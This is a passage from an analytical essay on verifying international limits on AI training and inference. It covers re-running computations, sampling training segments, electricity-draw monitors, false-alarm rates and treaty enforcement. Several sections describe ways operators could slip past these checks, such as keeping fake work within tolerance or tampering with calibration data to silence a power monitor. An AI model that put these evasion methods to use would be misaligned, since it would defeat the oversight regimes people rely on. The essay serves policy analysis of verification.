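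Karvonen and colleagues treat checking inference, the running of a finished model, as a hypothesis test. The verifier repeats the calculation with the operator's random seed and scores how far each reported token (a word or part of one) is from the one its own calculation produces. It raises an alarm if the average score exceeds a threshold set from honest runs. More than 98% of tokens normally match the verifier's. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a cheaper version with its numbers compressed to four bits.

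The alarm threshold depends on which differences are accepted as honest. When the researchers pooled runs from two types of chip, the honest range for one model widened enough to hide the smallest deviations they tested. They left one software package out of the pool because its harmless differences were as large as those from a real change to the calculation. They acknowledge that users must decide whether to accept such differences.

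*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes requiring an exact match, with no tolerance for rounding differences. Most of the rounding can be reproduced if the operator reports the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya's program, which needs no AI chip, predicted every bit of the results from four types of Nvidia chip. Without such a program, the verifier needs matching hardware. In tests in *EigenAI* (2026), outputs always matched on chips of the same design and never matched between an A100 and an H100. An exact check has no random error to allow for, so most false alarms would come from reporting mistakes, as they do when inspectors count chips.

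### Sampling a training run

An operator who fakes part of a declared training run can use the chips for something else. A verifier cannot check a run by repeating it from scratch, because two honest runs with different random starting points produce different models, but it can repeat short segments from saved copies of the model. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) had operators commit to these copies before a verifier re-ran ten segments chosen at random.

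Their system, which also screened each run's statistics, rejected no honest runs for two kinds of model and 4.4% for a third. It missed 31 to 47% of runs in which a tenth of the work was fake, 2 to 4% when three tenths was fake, and none when half was. The misses occurred mostly because the system checked a random sample of segments. If a share s of the segments is fake, the probability that k random segments include no fake ones is about (1 − s)^k.

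Re-running more segments catches smaller fakes but gives honest errors more chances to raise an alarm. For the third kind of model, the segment check alone raised false alarms in about 3% of honest runs, or 0.3% per segment if the errors are independent. On that assumption:

| Share of the run that is fake | Segments needed for 95% detection | Chance that an honest run raises an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
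| 30% | 9 | 3% |
| 10% | 29 | 8% |
| 1% | 299 | 60% |
| 0.32% | 935 | 94% |

The last row is the share of a year that a 10,000-chip site would need for one prohibited run. The other two kinds of model had no false alarms, so an inspectorate might do much better than this. But the largest model had only about 500,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the most advanced models have hundreds of billions or more.

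The tolerance for each segment also matters. Nguyen and colleagues set it at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest segments. On a scale where a wholly fake segment scores 1, this tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 for the third kind of model. One segment with 15 fake steps out of 50 scored 0.58 and passed because that verifier's tolerance was 0.65.

More re-runs do not help if the fake answers lie inside the tolerance. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested a system that compares the meaning of AI answers. A fixed threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest repetitions and rejected 104 of 105 answers to a different question, but it accepted 27 of 29 invented answers to the right question. A threshold fitted to the natural spread of each answer caught 19 of the 29, while the best fixed threshold that also rejected no honest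 answers caught nine.

### Watching the electricity supply

Verifiers could also measure the current each chip draws, without seeing any code. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used these measurements to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on a single chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current only during permitted work and built a monitor that raised an alarm when the current looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

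That is an excellent result for one chip, but the same rate across 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Since a large training run needs many chips, the verifier could respond only when many of them raised an alarm together. This would remove random false alarms, but not those caused by an innocent activity missing from the reference recordings, which could affect every chip at once. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

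A published false-alarm rate applies only to the kinds of innocent work included in the test. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes three detection rules with thresholds set to give a 1% false-alarm rate. When inference had regular peaks in demand, all three rules classified every example as training.

An operator could also tamper with the threshold. Kimpson set it at the level that 5% of the calibration recordings exceeded. Adding 18 recordings of training to the 340 recordings of permitted work raised the threshold so much that the detection rate for one form of hidden training fell from 100% to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no warning.

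### What the proposals do after an alarm

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* and Scher and Thiergart's report deal mainly with how to gather evidence. The first recommends re-running work on computers that both sides have secured, so that the evidence can be analysed confidentially. It suggests that refusing to cooperate could count as a violation. It also proposes that, if a monitoring device can switch chips off, several parties must approve doing so. Scher and Thiergart put the burden of explanation on the data centre and leave the judgment to the other governments. Under their proposal, inspectors routinely visit to count chips, without waiting for an alarm. Their report does not cover enforcement.

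Under the draft treaty, a government with a concern about another state notifies that state, the head of the treaty's technical body and its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The question is therefore less private than one raised in the old American-Soviet consultative commission. The other state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. If doubts remain, the council judges the matter and can order an inspection based on "credible information". Inspectors must be given access within 24 hours, and each country can be inspected at most 20 times a year. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions.

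Council decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, which no single state can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the draft also lets a state act alone if it has "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. It may sabotage or seize chips or, as a last resort, attack them, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The accusing state would therefore decide whether its own evidence justified acting, and a false alarm could start a war. The articles do not define "credible" or set a false-alarm rate.

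Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a milder agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. A joint secretariat compares the records with chip inventories and requests limited access to a site if something looks wrong. The two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on escalating consequences, such as tougher inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Daley asks for a rapid way to challenge a suspicious run but does not describe a private stage of questions.

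Tests can measure how often a method gives false alarms, but he thinks governments have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, so he doesn't set a false-alarm rate either. Opponents of an agreement can treat every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it. He proposes that the two sides test methods together before their positions harden, and publish the range of uncertainty where possible.

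### One missed violation or too many alarms

Scher and colleagues believe that superhuman AI could kill everyone and that nobody can allow it to happen "even once". On that view, almost any suspicion deserves an alarm. If one case in 1,000 is a violation and missing a violation is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the first section's cost rule requires a likelihood ratio of only 0.001, so the verifier should raise an alarm even when the evidence points strongly towards innocence.

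But their own notes weaken the assumption that missing a single violation would be catastrophic. They set the limit at 10^24 operations because that is below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous. A single run slightly over the limit would therefore probably not be fatal, and a much larger one would leave a bigger gap in the accounts. They could reply that the margin is shrinking, since by one estimate the computing needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. That is a reason to lower the limit over time, but it doesn't make it any safer to attack on the basis of weak evidence.

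Daley gives the best argument for caution about alarms. An inspector who checks a training run may also learn how a laboratory organises its work, or which sites serve the military. Fearing this, states restrict access, which leaves more doubt and leads to demands for more access. Frequent false alarms would speed up this cycle and use up the inspections states have agreed to.

Inspectors need not begin investigating an alarm by visiting the data centre. If trusted computers can re-run a segment of the computation and report only whether the results match, investigating a false alarm reveals very little about the data centre's work, so the alarm threshold can be low. Daley wants checks that separate the evidence of compliance from all other information, but he says it is still conjecture that they would work against a hostile state.

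Responding quickly is harder to reconcile with caution. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete four prohibited runs during the five days the draft allows for an explanation. Daley also thinks detection comes too late to serve as a warning if somebody has already copied the finished model. The verifier could have the chips switched off while the operator answers, and the draft already requires this whenever the technical body cannot get enough assurance. A pause is reversible, unlike an attack, but an honest site would lose about a sixth of its computing time if it had one five-day false alarm a month.
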